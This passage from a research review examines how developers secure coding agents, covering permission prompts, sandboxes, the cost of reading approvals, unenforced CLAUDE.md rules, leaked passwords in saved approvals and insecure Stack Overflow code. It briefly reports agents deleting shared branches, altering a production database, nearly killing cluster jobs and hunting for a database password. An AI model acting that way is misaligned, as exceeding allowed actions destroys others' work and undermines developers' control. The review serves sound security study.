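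One tiny company can't show how common this is, and a lead who publishes such an audit is probably more conscientious than most. The case is mainly useful for interpreting other evidence, because a researcher who counted approvals on GitHub would have found perfect compliance at Bashi AI. Manji could see more only because Claude Code keeps transcripts of its sessions for about 30 days. Many of the developers who told Wu and colleagues that they don't log their agents' actions probably have such transcripts too, without thinking of them as a precaution. Demand for better records seems high, since 58% of Salerno and colleagues' respondents wanted a lasting log of what the agent had done.

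### Why builders skip precautions

People complain most about the number of prompts. One of Salerno and colleagues' interviewees said there was no way to go through them all. Another, who sometimes bypasses permissions entirely, said there is no point in using an agent if "every 10 seconds I have to click something". A third of the survey respondents admitted becoming less careful over time, and the true share is probably higher, since this is unflattering to report.

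Builders review less when they face deadlines. One interviewee said that, with three hours to deliver something, they decided to test the result and ship it without reading anything. In Wu and colleagues' survey, half the respondents said they sometimes approve generated code they don't fully understand because rewriting it would take too long. Respondents who felt more pressure to keep up with others were more likely to say this. Employers who push agents for speed may therefore be getting some of that speed from reduced review.

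Some builders reject approval prompts on principle. Wauters quotes a commenter in a Hacker News discussion of the approval game who called the model of approving specific commands "absolutely bonkers". They pointed out that an agent can edit the files that a harmless-looking command will run, so the person approves a familiar command without knowing what it will now do. This is a good objection to relying on prompts alone, but a weaker reason to switch them off, because people can still use prompts to stop openly destructive commands, which players of the game caught most reliably.

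Anthropic calls sandboxes safe but "high-maintenance" because each new capability needs configuring, and a task that needs the network or the host computer breaks the isolation. For example, an agent in a sandbox without internet access can't install a missing package, so the developer has to open a connection, add the package by hand, or run the agent outside the sandbox. Anthropic was explaining why it built an alternative, but its description fits Nguyen and colleagues' finding that complexity puts developers off sandboxes. Neither source shows how many people set up a sandbox and then abandon it.

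People who have a sandbox are often less careful about permission requests. Three of Salerno and colleagues' interviewees paid less attention to requests in a controlled environment, and 82% of the survey respondents said they would be more willing to grant permission there. This is a reasonable trade as long as the sandbox contains the damage.

About a third of respondents (32%) watch an agent less closely after it has performed reliably. Users can learn from experience about common errors, such as a model regularly misusing a certain library, but experience is a poor guide to rare disasters. If one session in 1,000 caused serious harm, about three-quarters of users would see none in their first 300 sessions (0.999³⁰⁰ = 0.74). They would feel that they had tested the agent thoroughly, while the reports of harm on Reddit would come from the other quarter.

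There is less evidence that backups make people careless. One interviewee relied on backups and Git to recover from mistakes, but was wary of deletion requests and preferred to delete files by hand. When Wu and colleagues asked what would persuade people to give agents more autonomy, 19% of the 175 usable answers mentioned limiting or undoing damage. Good backups may therefore encourage people to delegate more work to agents.

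Finally, some people skip precautions because little is at stake. One participant in Dhanorkar and colleagues' study was happy to let an agent "run wild" on a prototype, but another, who was working on part of a larger system, read and approved every line. In Salerno and colleagues' survey, 31% of respondents said they are more careful at work than on personal projects.

### When skipping a precaution is rational

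Cormac Herley, a researcher at Microsoft, argued long before coding agents existed that people who ignore security advice may be making a sensible choice. *So Long, And No Thanks for the Externalities* (2009) considers advice about passwords, security warnings and website certificates. Such advice protects people from direct losses in attacks, but the effort it requires is a much larger burden. Everyone has to make this effort every day, while the benefit can't exceed the harm to the few who would otherwise become victims. For example, Herley says it makes little sense to give all users a daily task to spare 0.01% of them a modest annual pain.

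The argument carries over easily to permission prompts. Reading a prompt carefully is worthwhile if the cost is less than the benefit:

- cost = number of prompts × time per prompt × value of the time
- benefit = number of dangerous commands × extra share caught × loss per command

Suppose a developer sees 50 prompts a day on 220 working days, or 11,000 a year. Anthropic puts average use of Claude Code at 20 hours a week, so that would be roughly one prompt every five minutes. Reading each one properly takes an extra ten seconds, or about 31 hours a year, which costs $1,833 at $60 an hour.

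Now suppose that one of the 11,000 commands would destroy $500 worth of work. The developer would catch it 10% of the time by clicking through the prompts and 80% of the time by reading them, so reading would save an expected 0.7 × $500 = $350 but cost $1,833. With these figures, all invented except the hours of use, reading every prompt would pay off only if the command would destroy more than about $2,600 worth of work.

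The result changes if a few losses are very large. If 1% of dangerous commands cause $500,000 of damage, for instance by wiping a live database, and the rest still cost $500, the average loss is 0.99 × $500 + 0.01 × $500,000 = $5,495, and reading prevents 0.7 × $5,495 = $3,847 of it.

| What the developer reads | Yearly cost | Loss prevented if all losses are $500 | Loss prevented if 1% are $500,000 |
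|---|---|---|---|
| Every prompt | $1,833 | $350 | $3,847 |
| One prompt in ten, including the dangerous one | $183 | $350 | $3,847 |

On these numbers, reading every prompt is worthwhile only because it guards against a disaster that a given developer would face about once a century. Almost nobody will learn this from experience, because in nearly every year a careful developer spends 31 hours reading prompts and gets little or nothing for it.

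Much of the large loss would also fall on other people, which economists call an externality. If the database belongs to an employer and the data to its customers, the developer may lose only the $500 worth of work. Reading is then not worthwhile for the developer, even though it is worthwhile once everyone's losses are counted. Among Wu and colleagues' respondents, 49% worked with sensitive data and 38% with production systems, so many could cause losses that other people would bear.

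Agents inside Anthropic have deleted shared code branches after misreading an instruction, and have tried to change the structure of a production database. In another case, auto mode stopped an agent that was about to shut down processes across roughly 2,000 units of a computing cluster, which would have destroyed training jobs running on hundreds of chips. Anyone sharing that cluster could have lost work without having seen the command.

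If Herley is right, people will take more care when they have more to lose. The evidence is mixed. People say they read deletion requests more closely, and in Wu and colleagues' survey, approval without close review was least common for actions involving secrets. But the 65 respondents who worked on safety-critical systems, where a failure could cause physical, medical or operational harm, reported more of it than others for six of the seven action types. They may have had other safeguards, or the failures may mostly have endangered other people. Habit also seems to matter. Differences between developers explained 28% of the variation in how much autonomy people gave their agents, while differences between activities, such as testing and security work, explained 2%.

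People also need to know a risk before they can weigh it. *Dancing Pigs or Externalities?* (Redmiles, Mazurek and Dickerson, 2018) tested whether security decisions are rational by building a simulated bank account and telling participants the risk of a break-in. Agent users get no such figure, so builders who skip precautions are at best guessing that the risk is small, and the people who criticize them for it are guessing too.

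The example also makes an optimistic assumption about how well careful reading works. Even warned players in the approval game caught only about two-thirds of the threats, and attention fades over a long day. If reading raised the catch rate from 10% to only 30%, it would prevent $1,099 of loss in the case with rare disasters, less than the $1,833 it costs. Herley would then be right that reading every prompt isn't worth the cost, even counting harm to others.

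This is a stronger argument against frequent prompts than against precautions in general. In the second row of the table, the software asks only about the riskiest tenth of commands, and reading the prompts is worthwhile even when every loss is modest. A restricted access key takes time mainly to set up. If setup took eight hours a year and the key prevented 80% of the losses, it would cost $480 and save $400 if every loss were modest, or about $4,400 with the rare disaster included. The developer might still not bother, but the employer has good reason to require the key because it would bear much of the large loss. Some employers already choose such settings for their staff. Garner Health, an Anthropic customer, made auto mode the default for all 550 employees.

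## What do public repositories show that builders have set up?

A project's repository (its files and the history of changes to them) often contains traces of how someone set up a coding agent, such as an instruction file, a file of permission settings, or a password published by accident. These traces are a useful check on what builders report in surveys, but a lot of configuration never reaches a repository.

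### What a repository leaves out

Claude Code, which most of these studies examine, reads its settings from several places. A team's shared settings are in .claude/settings.json, which teams publish with the project. One person's settings for the project are in .claude/settings.local.json, which should stay on that person's computer. Settings for all of a person's projects are in their home folder, and a company can impose its own rules on every employee's copy. Someone who downloads public repositories can see the team file, and the local file if its owner has published it, but not the home folder or the company rules.

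Isolation is mostly invisible in a repository too. A developer who runs the agent in a virtual machine may have the same repository as one who runs it unprotected on a work laptop. Limits on an access key are also mostly invisible, because they are set in the account of the service that issued it. Finding no precautions in a repository is therefore weak evidence that the builder was careless. A file that sets up a precaution is better evidence that the builder took care, although they may have copied it from another project without reading it.

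Public repositories may also make builders look more careful than they are. GitGuardian, a security vendor, found that companies' internal repositories were six times more likely than public ones to have passwords or keys written into them, according to SC Media. People may take more care when strangers can read their code.

### What builders write in instruction files

In *Agent READMEs*, Chatlatanagulchai, Li and colleagues (2025) searched 8,370 GitHub projects for files named CLAUDE.md, AGENTS.md or copilot-instructions.md. All the projects had contributions from coding agents and at least five stars, which users give to projects they like. The search found 2,303 of these files in 1,925 projects. About 77% of the projects had none of the three, though some may have used other files, such as Cursor's rules.

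The team read only 332 of the 2,303 files for their content. Two people sorted the instructions in those files into 16 categories. They agreed on 80.3% of the labels, and a third person settled the rest.

| Subject | Share of the 332 files |
|---|---|
| Test procedures | 75.9% |
| How to write the code | 70.8% |
| Structure of the software | 68.1% |
| Development process, including version control | 65.1% |
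| The agent's role and behaviour | 24.1% |
| Security | 14.8% |
| Performance | 14.5% |

The security figure amounts to 49 files. With a sample of this size, the true share among all 2,303 files is probably between 11% and 19%.

Chatlatanagulchai and colleagues conclude that developers provide few guardrails to keep agent-written code secure. That is a reasonable reading, but the figure is little help in judging restrictions on the agent itself, because the security category covers the security of the software. It would include an instruction to check what website visitors type into a form, for example, but an instruction never to upload changes without approval would probably fall under the development process. Test procedures are also a precaution of sorts, because an agent that runs the tests after every change will catch some of its own errors.

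A study of 12,110 files of Cursor rules, which Yan cites in the paper discussed below, found that about 4.4% of the instructions it coded concerned security. The *Agent READMEs* figure for security is instead a share of files, in which a file with one security instruction among 20 counts fully, even though only 5% of its instructions concern security. Recalculated as a share of all 2,069 labels, the *Agent READMEs* figure is 2.4%. Labels and instructions are different units, so the comparison is rough, but it doesn't suggest that Cursor users write less about security.

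Instruction files also change often. Between 59% and 67% of them, depending on the agent, had been edited more than once. In a sample of 100 later edits, 66 added instructions and only 19 deleted any. Rules therefore accumulate, and a single snapshot misses any added later, perhaps after an accident.

### Which written rules the software can enforce

Yan (2026) measured how often Claude Code has a built-in control that matches a written security rule. The "deny" in the paper's title, *When "Do Not" Is Not deny*, is a setting that blocks an action before the agent can take it.

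Yan searched GitHub for CLAUDE.md files on 14 August 2026 and kept 481, each from a different repository. A program split the files into lines or sentences and picked out 4,661 candidate rules containing words such as "must", "never" or "do not". A language model then marked 870 of these as security-related, meaning that breaking them could expose or alter data, interrupt a system, bypass a required approval or harm someone's privacy.

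These 870 rules came from 201 of the 481 repositories, or 42%, nearly three times the 14.8% in *Agent READMEs*. Yan's files are newer and come from a different sample, but much of the gap is probably due to Yan's definition, which includes rules about approval and deletion. The 42% figure is the more relevant one for estimating how many builders tell their agents what not to do.

| Subject of the rule | Security rules | Share the model matched to a control |
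|---|---|---|
| Authorisation and approval | 290 | 6.9% |
| Destructive commands | 248 | 31.5% |
| Passwords and keys | 140 | 20.0% |
| Personal data | 54 | 5.6% |
| Network access | 34 | 26.5% |
| Other | 104 | 5.8% |

The table is a rough guide because the model and a human reader chose the same subject only 57% of the time, after weighting, and the model found too many matches. Even so, most of the rules concern approval or destructive commands, which fits the complaints on Reddit about deleted files and ignored orders.

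Two real rules show the difference between having a control and not having one. The first is "Do not run rails credentials". Rails is a toolkit for building websites, and this command gives access to a project's stored passwords and keys. A developer can put the command on Claude Code's deny list. Claude Code then checks each command the agent proposes against the list and blocks any match. This control covers the whole rule as written, but it may not cover everything the developer wanted, since an agent could try to get at the same passwords with a script.

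The second rule is "Never commit secrets or tokens", where committing means saving changes to the project's history. Claude Code can recognise the commit command, but its built-in controls can't read the changes being saved, so they can't detect a password in them. Denying all commits would stop legitimate work, and asking for approval each time would leave a person to search the changes for passwords. Enforcing the rule takes another tool, such as a secret scanner, which searches text for passwords and keys and can run automatically before each commit.

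### From 16% to 4%

The language model found a matching control for 144 of the 870 rules, or 16.6%. Two security practitioners then labelled 180 of the candidates without seeing its answers or each other's. Of the 115 rules that both considered security-related, they agreed on 111 about whether a control existed. After they had settled their differences, their labels supported only 35% of the model's matches and added none that it had missed. The model had been right about 89.4% of the rules it marked as security-related, but had found only 67.2% of all the security rules among the candidates. Applied to the whole collection, these rates give

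- rules with a matching control = 144 × 0.35 = 50.4
- security rules = 870 × 0.894 / 0.672 = 1,157
- share with a matching control = 50.4 / 1,157 = 4.4%

The 95% confidence interval is 2.6% to 6.7%. The match with the share of security instructions in the Cursor study is a coincidence. One practitioner also tried a looser standard, which counted a control if it could target the right command, file or web address, even if it didn't cover the whole rule. That gave 14.3%.

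The 4.4% figure is the right one for judging whether Claude Code can enforce a rule exactly as written, but it understates how much protection the settings could offer. One of the rules that failed the strict standard told the agent to run "npm publish", which releases a package to the public, only when cutting a release. Claude Code can't determine whether a release is planned, so no setting captures the rule exactly. But most projects publish rarely, so a permission prompt before every "npm publish" would give nearly the same protection with very little trouble.

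The upper limit may be higher than 16.6%. When Yan ran the same model on CLAUDE.md files from *Agent READMEs*, it found matches for 25.1% of the security rules. Nobody checked those labels by hand, and the model had overcounted badly in the first set, so the true figure is probably much lower. By any of these estimates, about three-quarters or more of the rules rely on the agent's model or on some additional tool.

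The person who writes a rule can't easily tell whether a control exists for it. Emphatic wording doesn't help them tell. The model found matching controls for 23% of rules with "never", 19% with "do not" and 7% with "must", with wide margins of error. Neither CLAUDE.md nor Claude Code shows which rules have controls. Yan suggests that the software should show beside each rule whether a control backs it, which seems better than expecting every builder to study the permissions documentation.

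One of the study's three main limits is that the program used to pick out candidate rules missed many of them. A practitioner who read 50 files in full found 95 security rules, of which the program had caught 63, a recall of 66.3% (interval 48.8% to 82.0%). The program tended to miss rules written as flat statements without a word like "never", and those may have controls more or less often than the rules it caught.

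The files are also not a random sample, because GitHub's code search returns at most 1,000 results, ranked by relevance. Fifty-eight percent of the repositories had no stars, and the rules in large, established projects may be different.

Finally, Yan tested whether a control exists but not whether anyone has switched it on. A project could have a deny rule for every sentence that allows one, or it could have no deny rules at all. It could also enforce its rules outside Claude Code, such as with automatic checks on every proposed change.

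### Do agents obey the rules?

A rule without a control can still work if the model follows it. McMillan (2026), in *Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files*, tested this in 1,650 Claude Code sessions. The instruction file told the agent to add the comment "// @tracked" at the start of every function (a self-contained block of code) it wrote or changed. Without the instruction, the agent never added the comment in 1,669 functions, so software could measure obedience by looking for it.

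McMillan varied the length of the file from 25 to 500 lines, the position of the rule, the number of files, and whether another file contradicted the rule. None of these made a detectable difference. For length and contradiction, the results were at least ten times as likely if there was no effect as if there was one. For position and the number of files, the test only failed to find an effect. Some practitioners advise keeping CLAUDE.md below about 300 lines, but this experiment does not support the idea that an agent follows rules more reliably when the file is shorter.

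Obedience declined during a session. With each further function, the odds that the agent would add the comment fell by about 5.6%. If an agent started at 90% and the decline were steady, it would be at about 83% ten functions later. The actual decline was uneven, and much of it came early, with the first omission typically at the fourth function. The type of work affected obedience more than anything in the file did, with a difference of 26.2 percentage points between reworking an existing sidebar and building a new page of statistics.

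It is hard to say how far this applies to security rules. Writing the comment doesn't interfere with the agent's task, whereas a security rule may stop the agent from finishing it, as happened when Cursor went looking for a database password. That suggests agents would break security rules more often. But a model may treat a ban on deleting data as more important than a rule about comments. The models, Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, are also no longer Anthropic's newest. The early omissions are still a useful warning for builders who test a rule once, see the agent follow it and conclude that it works.

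Written rules also seem to help, even when nothing enforces them. Yan cites a finding that removing one sentence about the limits of an agent's task raised the rate of actions outside those limits from 0.0% to 17.1%. The same source found weaknesses in most of the lists of banned commands built into products, so built-in controls may fail too.

### What people let Claude Code do without asking

Permission settings are more direct evidence of behaviour than instruction files, because the software acts on them. In January 2026 the security vendor UpGuard (2026) published an analysis of 18,470 local settings files from public GitHub repositories. Each file lists the commands that Claude Code may run without a permission prompt.

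| Command allowed with any arguments | What it can do | Share of files |
|---|---|---|
| find | Search for files, and run another command on the results | 29.0% |
| rm | Delete files | 22.2% |
| curl | Download from or send data to any web address | 21.3% |
| git push | Upload changes to the project's shared copy | 19.7% |
| python | Run any Python script | 14.5% |
| bash | Run any shell command | 2.6% |

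The last row makes the files look safer than they are, since permission to run any Python script is nearly as broad. UpGuard also points out that "find", a search command, can run other commands. Some builders have probably granted far more access than they realised. UpGuard partly blames Claude Code, which can suggest rules that allow a command with any arguments when a user keeps approving similar requests.

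UpGuard claimed in a press release that one in five developers had given AI tools "unrestricted workstation access", which its data don't show. The figure seems to come from the shares for deletion and uploading, which are percentages of files, not developers, and one developer may have a file in each of ten projects. Permission to delete files without asking is also dangerous, but it isn't unrestricted access.

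The choice of files also affects the result, in both directions. Choosing "don't ask again" at a permission prompt adds a rule to this file, so people who approve each command separately may not have the file. Leaving them out would make builders look more permissive than they are. People who publish a file that should stay on their own computer may also be less careful than others. But someone who bypasses permission checks has no need to save rules, so the most permissive users may be missing too. Anthropic's own records are better evidence of what share of users have saved such rules.

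Only 1.1% of the files contained any deny rule. Among Wu and colleagues' respondents, 53% said they restrict the agent's access, but the two figures measure different things, so the gap doesn't necessarily show that builders overstate what they do. Builders can create a permission with a click but usually have to write a deny rule by hand, and those who do may well put it in the team file or the home folder. The respondents may also have had separate user accounts or sandboxes in mind. The 1.1% does suggest that people rarely go back to add limits to a local file once it has filled up with permissions.

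### Passwords in saved approvals

In November 2026 the security vendor Apiiro reported that some of these settings files held passwords. UpGuard, another security vendor, had assumed that they held none, which would explain why people were willing to publish them.

Suppose a developer asks Claude Code to look something up in a database, and the agent proposes a command that includes the database password because the connection won't work without it. If the developer chooses "Yes, and don't ask again", Claude Code may save the entire command, password included, as a rule in the local settings file. If that file reaches a public repository, anyone can read the password. According to KIberblick's *Claude Code speichert Passwörter in Freigaben* (2026), Apiiro compared 16 coding agents and found that only Claude Code saved full commands in a project file by default.

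Apiiro found 2,539 secrets in 1,994 repositories, according to Smith's *The Convenience Click That Put 2,539 Secrets on Public GitHub* (2026). IT Post's *「次から聞かないで」で鍵まで保存。Claude Codeの設定ファイルから秘密情報2,539件、Apiiroが公表* (2026) breaks down the total more fully.

| Where Apiiro looked | Files searched | Files with a secret | Secrets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current local settings files | 104,185 | 1,122 (1.1%) | 1,379 |
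| Earlier versions of those files | Not given | Not given | 734 more |
| Team settings files | 76,011 | 298 (0.4%) | Part of the remaining 426 |
| Chat transcripts and other files | Not given | Not given | Part of the remaining 426 |

About 83% of the 2,539 secrets therefore come from current or earlier versions of local settings files. Some of the others were in chat transcripts, so saved approvals don't account for all of them. Some reports also confuse the number of files with the number of secrets. InfoQ's *Claude Code Has Been Leaking Secrets through its "Don't Ask Again" Feature* (2026) gives 1,122 as the number of secrets in local settings files, but that is the number of files.

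The 1.1% is the best figure for how common the problem is among published files. Some of the 1,994 repositories had secrets only outside the local settings file, so dividing 1,994 by the roughly 104,000 repositories that contain the file, which gives 1.9%, is invalid. None of these figures gives the share of Claude Code users who have leaked a password, since most users never publish the file.

People who have saved more approvals are more likely to leak a password. One in ten files with more than 8 kilobytes of saved rules contained a secret, compared with fewer than one in 500 files under 500 bytes.

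Lakera, also a security vendor, found a higher rate in a smaller collection. It monitored about 46,500 packages on npm, the main site for sharing JavaScript code, and found the local settings file in 428 of them. Of these files, 33 (7.7%) contained credentials. People who publish packages may be more likely to have keys in their commands, and Lakera may have counted more kinds of credential than Apiiro, which counted only keys in a provider's known format and passwords or tokens that appeared with a public address.

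### How the files became public

When Claude Code first creates the local file in a project under version control, it sets version control on that computer to ignore the file, but it doesn't add that instruction to the project itself. The instruction doesn't protect the file if someone copies the project to another computer, or turns a folder into a repository only after the file exists. It also has no effect on a file that is already in the repository, so every newly saved approval goes into a file that people are publishing.

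Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code at Anthropic, said on Hacker News that these cases arose when people created the files and added them to the repository by hand, according to TechSpot's *Claude Code's "don't ask again" button is leaking passwords and API keys* (2026). Apiiro found that in 539 of 1,105 repositories it traced, a commit with Claude as co-author had changed the settings file. Both accounts can be true, since a person may have added the file first and the agent's commits may then have added new passwords to it. A co-author line doesn't show who first decided to include the file, or whether anyone looked at it.

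The leaks are better evidence of a poor default than of indifference to security. Many of these builders probably didn't think they were doing anything careless. They may have kept their .env file out of the repository, as forum users recommend, and still published the same password in a settings file they had never opened. Claude Code's instructions for making commits include a warning about .env, but KIberblick notes that they don't mention the settings file.

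Apiiro ran two popular secret scanners, gitleaks and TruffleHog, on the 1,122 affected files. Gitleaks flagged 564, TruffleHog flagged 643, and neither flagged the remaining 215 (19%). Scanners are good at recognising keys with a standard format, but a password that someone chose can look like any other word in a command. A builder who adds a scanner to enforce "Never commit secrets or tokens" therefore still needs to keep passwords out of commands, for example by having the command read them from a protected store.

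Apiiro didn't try any of the secrets, so nobody knows how many still worked, though one organisation it notified confirmed that its key was live. The median file containing a secret had been in the repository for 217 days, and old secrets often remain usable. SC Media reports that GitGuardian found 64% of the secrets exposed in 2022 were still active in 2025. The owner has to replace an exposed secret, because deleting the file still leaves the secret in the project's history and in other people's copies.

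Other agent files have similar problems. GitGuardian found more than 24,000 secrets in public MCP server settings. Radware's *The New .env* describes live keys in instruction files. Radware, like the other companies here, sells security products and has an interest in alarming results. However, anyone with access to the same public files can check such findings.

Users had reported the problem with saved approvals long before Apiiro did. One described it in Claude Code's issue tracker in August 2025, and others followed. TechSpot reports that all of those issues closed automatically after 60 days of inactivity, without a fix. After Apiiro's report, Cherny said the team was considering a basic secret scan and other ways to prevent the leaks.

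## How did insecure code spread from Stack Overflow?

Public repositories show what builders have set up, but seldom where they learned it. The sources of ordinary code are easier to trace. Before coding agents, researchers traced insecure examples from Stack Overflow into phone apps and open-source projects, and tested whether using the site made programmers' code less secure. Stack Overflow now receives few new questions, so these studies mostly describe the past. But the case is unusually well documented, and it is a useful model of how unsafe advice spreads among programmers.

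### One snippet, from question to release

Suppose a developer in 2013 is connecting an Android app to a test server. When an app opens a secure connection, the server presents a certificate, a signed statement that ties its web address to a cryptographic key. The app checks that a recognised authority signed the certificate and that the address matches. Without this check, someone who controls the network, for instance in a café, could pose as the server and read everything the app sends, which is called a man-in-the-middle attack. The developer signed the test server's certificate themselves, so the check fails and the app reports an error.

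The developer posts the error on Stack Overflow. Someone replies with a few lines of Java that replace the app's TrustManager, the component that checks certificates, with one whose checking methods are empty. The empty methods never throw an exception, so the app now accepts any certificate. The error disappears, and the developer marks the answer as accepted.

Other people with the same error find the page and vote for the answer. In *How Reliable is the Crowdsourced Knowledge of Security Implementation?*, Chen, Fischer and colleagues (2019) think code like this gets votes mainly because it is simple and makes connection errors go away. A secure solution needs a proper certificate, or code that recognises the test server's own certificate, and takes longer to write.

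People then copy the snippet, sometimes into further answers. Chen and colleagues found near-identical versions of such code in 32 Stack Overflow answers, 13 of which the askers had accepted. One answer warned against using the code in a finished product, six others had a comment about the danger, and the other 25 had no warning.

Finally the developer releases the app, and it works normally because a legitimate server passes an empty check as easily as a real one. Some developers release such code by accident. *Stack Overflow Considered Harmful?* (Fischer, Böttinger and colleagues, 2017) cites interviews with developers who had switched off the checks for testing and forgot to switch them back on.

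### Matching snippets to Android apps

Fischer and colleagues tried to measure how much insecure code had reached real apps. They downloaded all Stack Overflow posts as of March 2016 and took about 818,000 questions tagged "android" and 1.2 million answers. A program then picked out 3,834 distinct snippets that used a security library.

Two people labelled the 1,360 snippets from answers as secure or insecure, and a third settled disagreements. They found 420 insecure snippets, even though their standard was lenient. A snippet counted as insecure only if it had an obvious flaw, such as an empty certificate check, an outdated cipher or an encryption key written into the code. If its safety depended on something the developer still had to fill in, it counted as secure.

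The team used these labels to train a classifier that used only the words and symbols in the code. It flagged another 741 of the 2,474 snippets from questions as insecure, for a total of 1,161. In its best test run, the classifier identified 65 of 84 insecure snippets and wrongly flagged seven of 188 secure ones, so the true total was probably somewhat higher.

Finding the snippets in apps was harder, because the app store distributes compiled programs rather than the code people wrote. Fischer and colleagues converted both into the same intermediate form. They broke each method (a named block of code) into parts, counted the instructions of each type in a part and the connections between them, and compared the counts:

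similarity = sum of min(xᵢ, yᵢ) / sum of max(xᵢ, yᵢ)

Here xᵢ is a count from the snippet and yᵢ the matching count from the app. An app counted as containing a snippet only if every part reached a similarity of 0.91 and the app's method included all the snippet's fixed values and security calls. This threshold is strict enough that, if we count only instructions, a ten-instruction part with one instruction added fails with a score of 10/11 = 0.909. About a quarter of the security-related snippets had too many errors to convert, so the search didn't cover all 1,161 insecure ones.

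The team searched 1,305,820 free apps from Google Play, which it downloaded between October 2015 and May 2016.

| Insecure code found | Apps | Share of all apps |
|---|---|---|
| At least one insecure snippet | 196,403 | 15.0% |
| The most common insecure snippet | 180,388 | 13.8% |
| Any other insecure snippet | 43,941 | 3.4% |

The affected apps included 4,243 finance apps, which surprised the researchers because they had expected more care there.

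### Why 169 apps per snippet is misleading

Two snippets inflate the average of about 169 apps per snippet (196,403 apps divided by 1,161 snippets). One of them appears in 92% of the apps. The other 1,160 snippets average 38 apps each, and 18,000 of the 43,941 apps that contain them have the same encryption example, which uses a mode that can leave patterns in the data visible. Many of the 1,161 snippets may never have reached any app.

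The paper's own average is 4,540 apps per insecure snippet, apparently because it excludes snippets found in no apps and counts an app once for each snippet it contains. The two averages differ by a factor of 27, and neither represents a typical snippet.

A bigger problem is that a match for the most common snippet doesn't show that the code came from Stack Overflow. The snippet is a TrustManager whose methods are all empty. It has no calls or fixed values to compare, so Fischer and colleagues matched it by the names of its three methods. Java requires those names in every TrustManager of this kind, so an app would also match if its developer had found the technique on a blog or installed a library that contained it.

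The snippet also seems to come from a question. Of the apps with insecure certificate code, 182,659 matched code in a question and 22,040 matched code in an answer. This is odd, because people usually post code in a question when something is wrong with it.

The 180,388 figure is therefore good evidence that many apps had switched off certificate checks, but weak evidence of where their developers learned to do so. An earlier study that Fischer and colleagues cite had already found 8% of 13,500 popular free apps open to man-in-the-middle attacks. The 43,941 figure is a better estimate of copying, though two people can write the same short encryption example independently.

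Fischer and colleagues accept that they can't prove where the code came from. They argue that Stack Overflow is the likely source because it was the most popular site of its kind, and because snippets with more views turned up in more apps. This link is suggestive, but if a programming problem is common, more people will view the page and more developers will write similar code on their own.

For secure connections, 183,268 apps contained an insecure snippet and only 441 contained a secure one. This comparison can also mislead, because Android checks certificates by default and a developer who wants the normal check doesn't need a snippet. Most people who looked for code here probably wanted to get around the check.

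### Duplicates, votes and views

Chen and colleagues used software to find near-duplicates among 25,855 Stack Overflow snippets that seemed to concern Java security, then labelled the 8,690 duplicated snippets by hand. These formed 2,657 groups, of which 587 contained only secure code, 326 only insecure code, and 40 a mixture. The rest had nothing to do with security. Insecure groups averaged 3.8 snippets, compared with 3.0 for secure groups.

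The relevant snippets came from 785 secure answers and 644 insecure ones (45%). Among answers about secure connections, 70% were insecure. These figures cover only duplicated code, and some of it became insecure after its author posted it, as researchers found attacks on older methods.

Chen and colleagues found 109 users who had reused their own code to answer several questions, and 49 of them had repeated insecure code. One of them, an Android expert in the top 2% of users by reputation, had posted nine insecure snippets, apparently without knowing about the flaws. Stack Overflow awards reputation points for votes, which encourages people to answer as many questions as possible. In 46 of the 103 duplicate pairs the team checked, the code didn't directly answer the question.

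| Average per answer | Secure | Insecure |
|---|---|---|
| Score (votes for minus votes against) | 5 | 14 |
| Views of the page | 18,713 | 36,580 |

The table makes readers seem to prefer insecure answers, probably because a few very popular posts account for most of the gap in scores. When Chen and colleagues compared the answers' ranks instead of their averages, they found no significant difference in score (p = 0.97). The difference in views was significant but tiny (Cliff's delta = 0.10), meaning that a randomly chosen insecure answer would have more views than a randomly chosen secure one about 55% of the time.

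Votes therefore neither favour insecure code nor help readers avoid it. Acceptance doesn't help either, since 45% of the answers that askers accepted were insecure, the same share as among all answers. Reputation helps a little, as 34% of answers from users with at least 20,000 points were insecure.

Python answers had similar problems. *Stack Overflow Meets Replication* (Jallow and Bugiel, 2025) repeated Rahman and colleagues' study of Python questions that GitHub projects had cited in their code. In the original 2018 data, 18.1% of 10,861 questions had at least one insecure answer. In posts up to June 2022, the share was 4.9% of 12,095 questions.

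The drop may not mean that people cleaned up the old answers, because the newer data contained more answers but fewer than half as many snippets. The number of snippets open to code injection, which lets an attacker run their own commands, rose from 2,319 to 5,734. Neither study found that users with a high reputation were less likely to post insecure code.

The evidence of copying is better for C++. Verdi and colleagues traced 69 vulnerable Stack Overflow snippets to more than 2,850 GitHub projects, according to *Measuring the Effects of Stack Overflow Code Snippet Evolution on Open-Source Software* (Jallow, Schilling and colleagues). Verdi's team relied on projects that credited Stack Overflow in their code, so there is little doubt about where the snippets came from. Most people who copy code don't give credit, so the real number is probably higher.

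### An experiment on cause

Finding the same code on Stack Overflow and elsewhere doesn't show that the site makes software less secure, because developers in a hurry might use it more and also write insecure code whatever they read. Acar, Backes and colleagues (2017) describe an experiment, first published in 2016, that separates these explanations by controlling which sources people could use.

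The researchers recruited 54 people who knew Android programming, 89% of them students, and assigned them in turn to four groups. One group could use only Stack Overflow, another only Android's official documentation, and a third only two books. The fourth could use the books and anything on the web.

Each participant had 20 to 30 minutes for each of four tasks. One was to connect securely to a server whose certificate didn't match its address, much like the developer's problem above. The others were to store a password, to let other apps by the same developer use part of the app, and to make a button dial a phone number. Each task had both secure and insecure solutions, and the researchers had checked that every source contained a secure one. The instructions didn't mention security.

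| Source | Tasks | Working solutions | Working and secure | Working but insecure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stack Overflow | 52 | 35 (67%) | 18 (35%) | 17 (33%) |
| Official documentation | 52 | 21 (40%) | 18 (35%) | 3 (6%) |
| Books | 56 | 37 (66%) | 27 (48%) | 10 (18%) |
| Free choice | 56 | 29 (52%) | 19 (34%) | 10 (18%) |

Acar and colleagues found that 51% of working solutions were secure in the Stack Overflow group, compared with 86% in the group that used the official documentation, a statistically significant difference. But both groups produced the same number of secure working solutions, 18. The Stack Overflow group's percentage was lower because it also produced 14 more insecure ones. The documentation group more often failed to produce a working solution.

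This is still a real harm, since only an app that runs can expose anyone's password. But it helps explain why telling developers to read the manual achieves so little. In this experiment, switching from Stack Overflow to the official documentation would have left them with 40% fewer working solutions. Developers who used books, however, finished about as many tasks as the Stack Overflow group, and more of their solutions were secure, so a source can be both quick to use and fairly safe.

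The free-choice group probably comes closest to normal work. Its members mostly read the official documentation, but as time ran out they often pasted code from Stack Overflow.

The experiment's groups were small and its deadlines were artificial. Professional programmers might also choose their sources more carefully, though the 14 who took part did no better on security than the students. The experiment doesn't separate the effect of copying from other effects of using the site, such as reading poor explanations. Still, it is much stronger evidence than the app searches that the choice of source itself can lead to insecure code.

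### Warnings and edited answers

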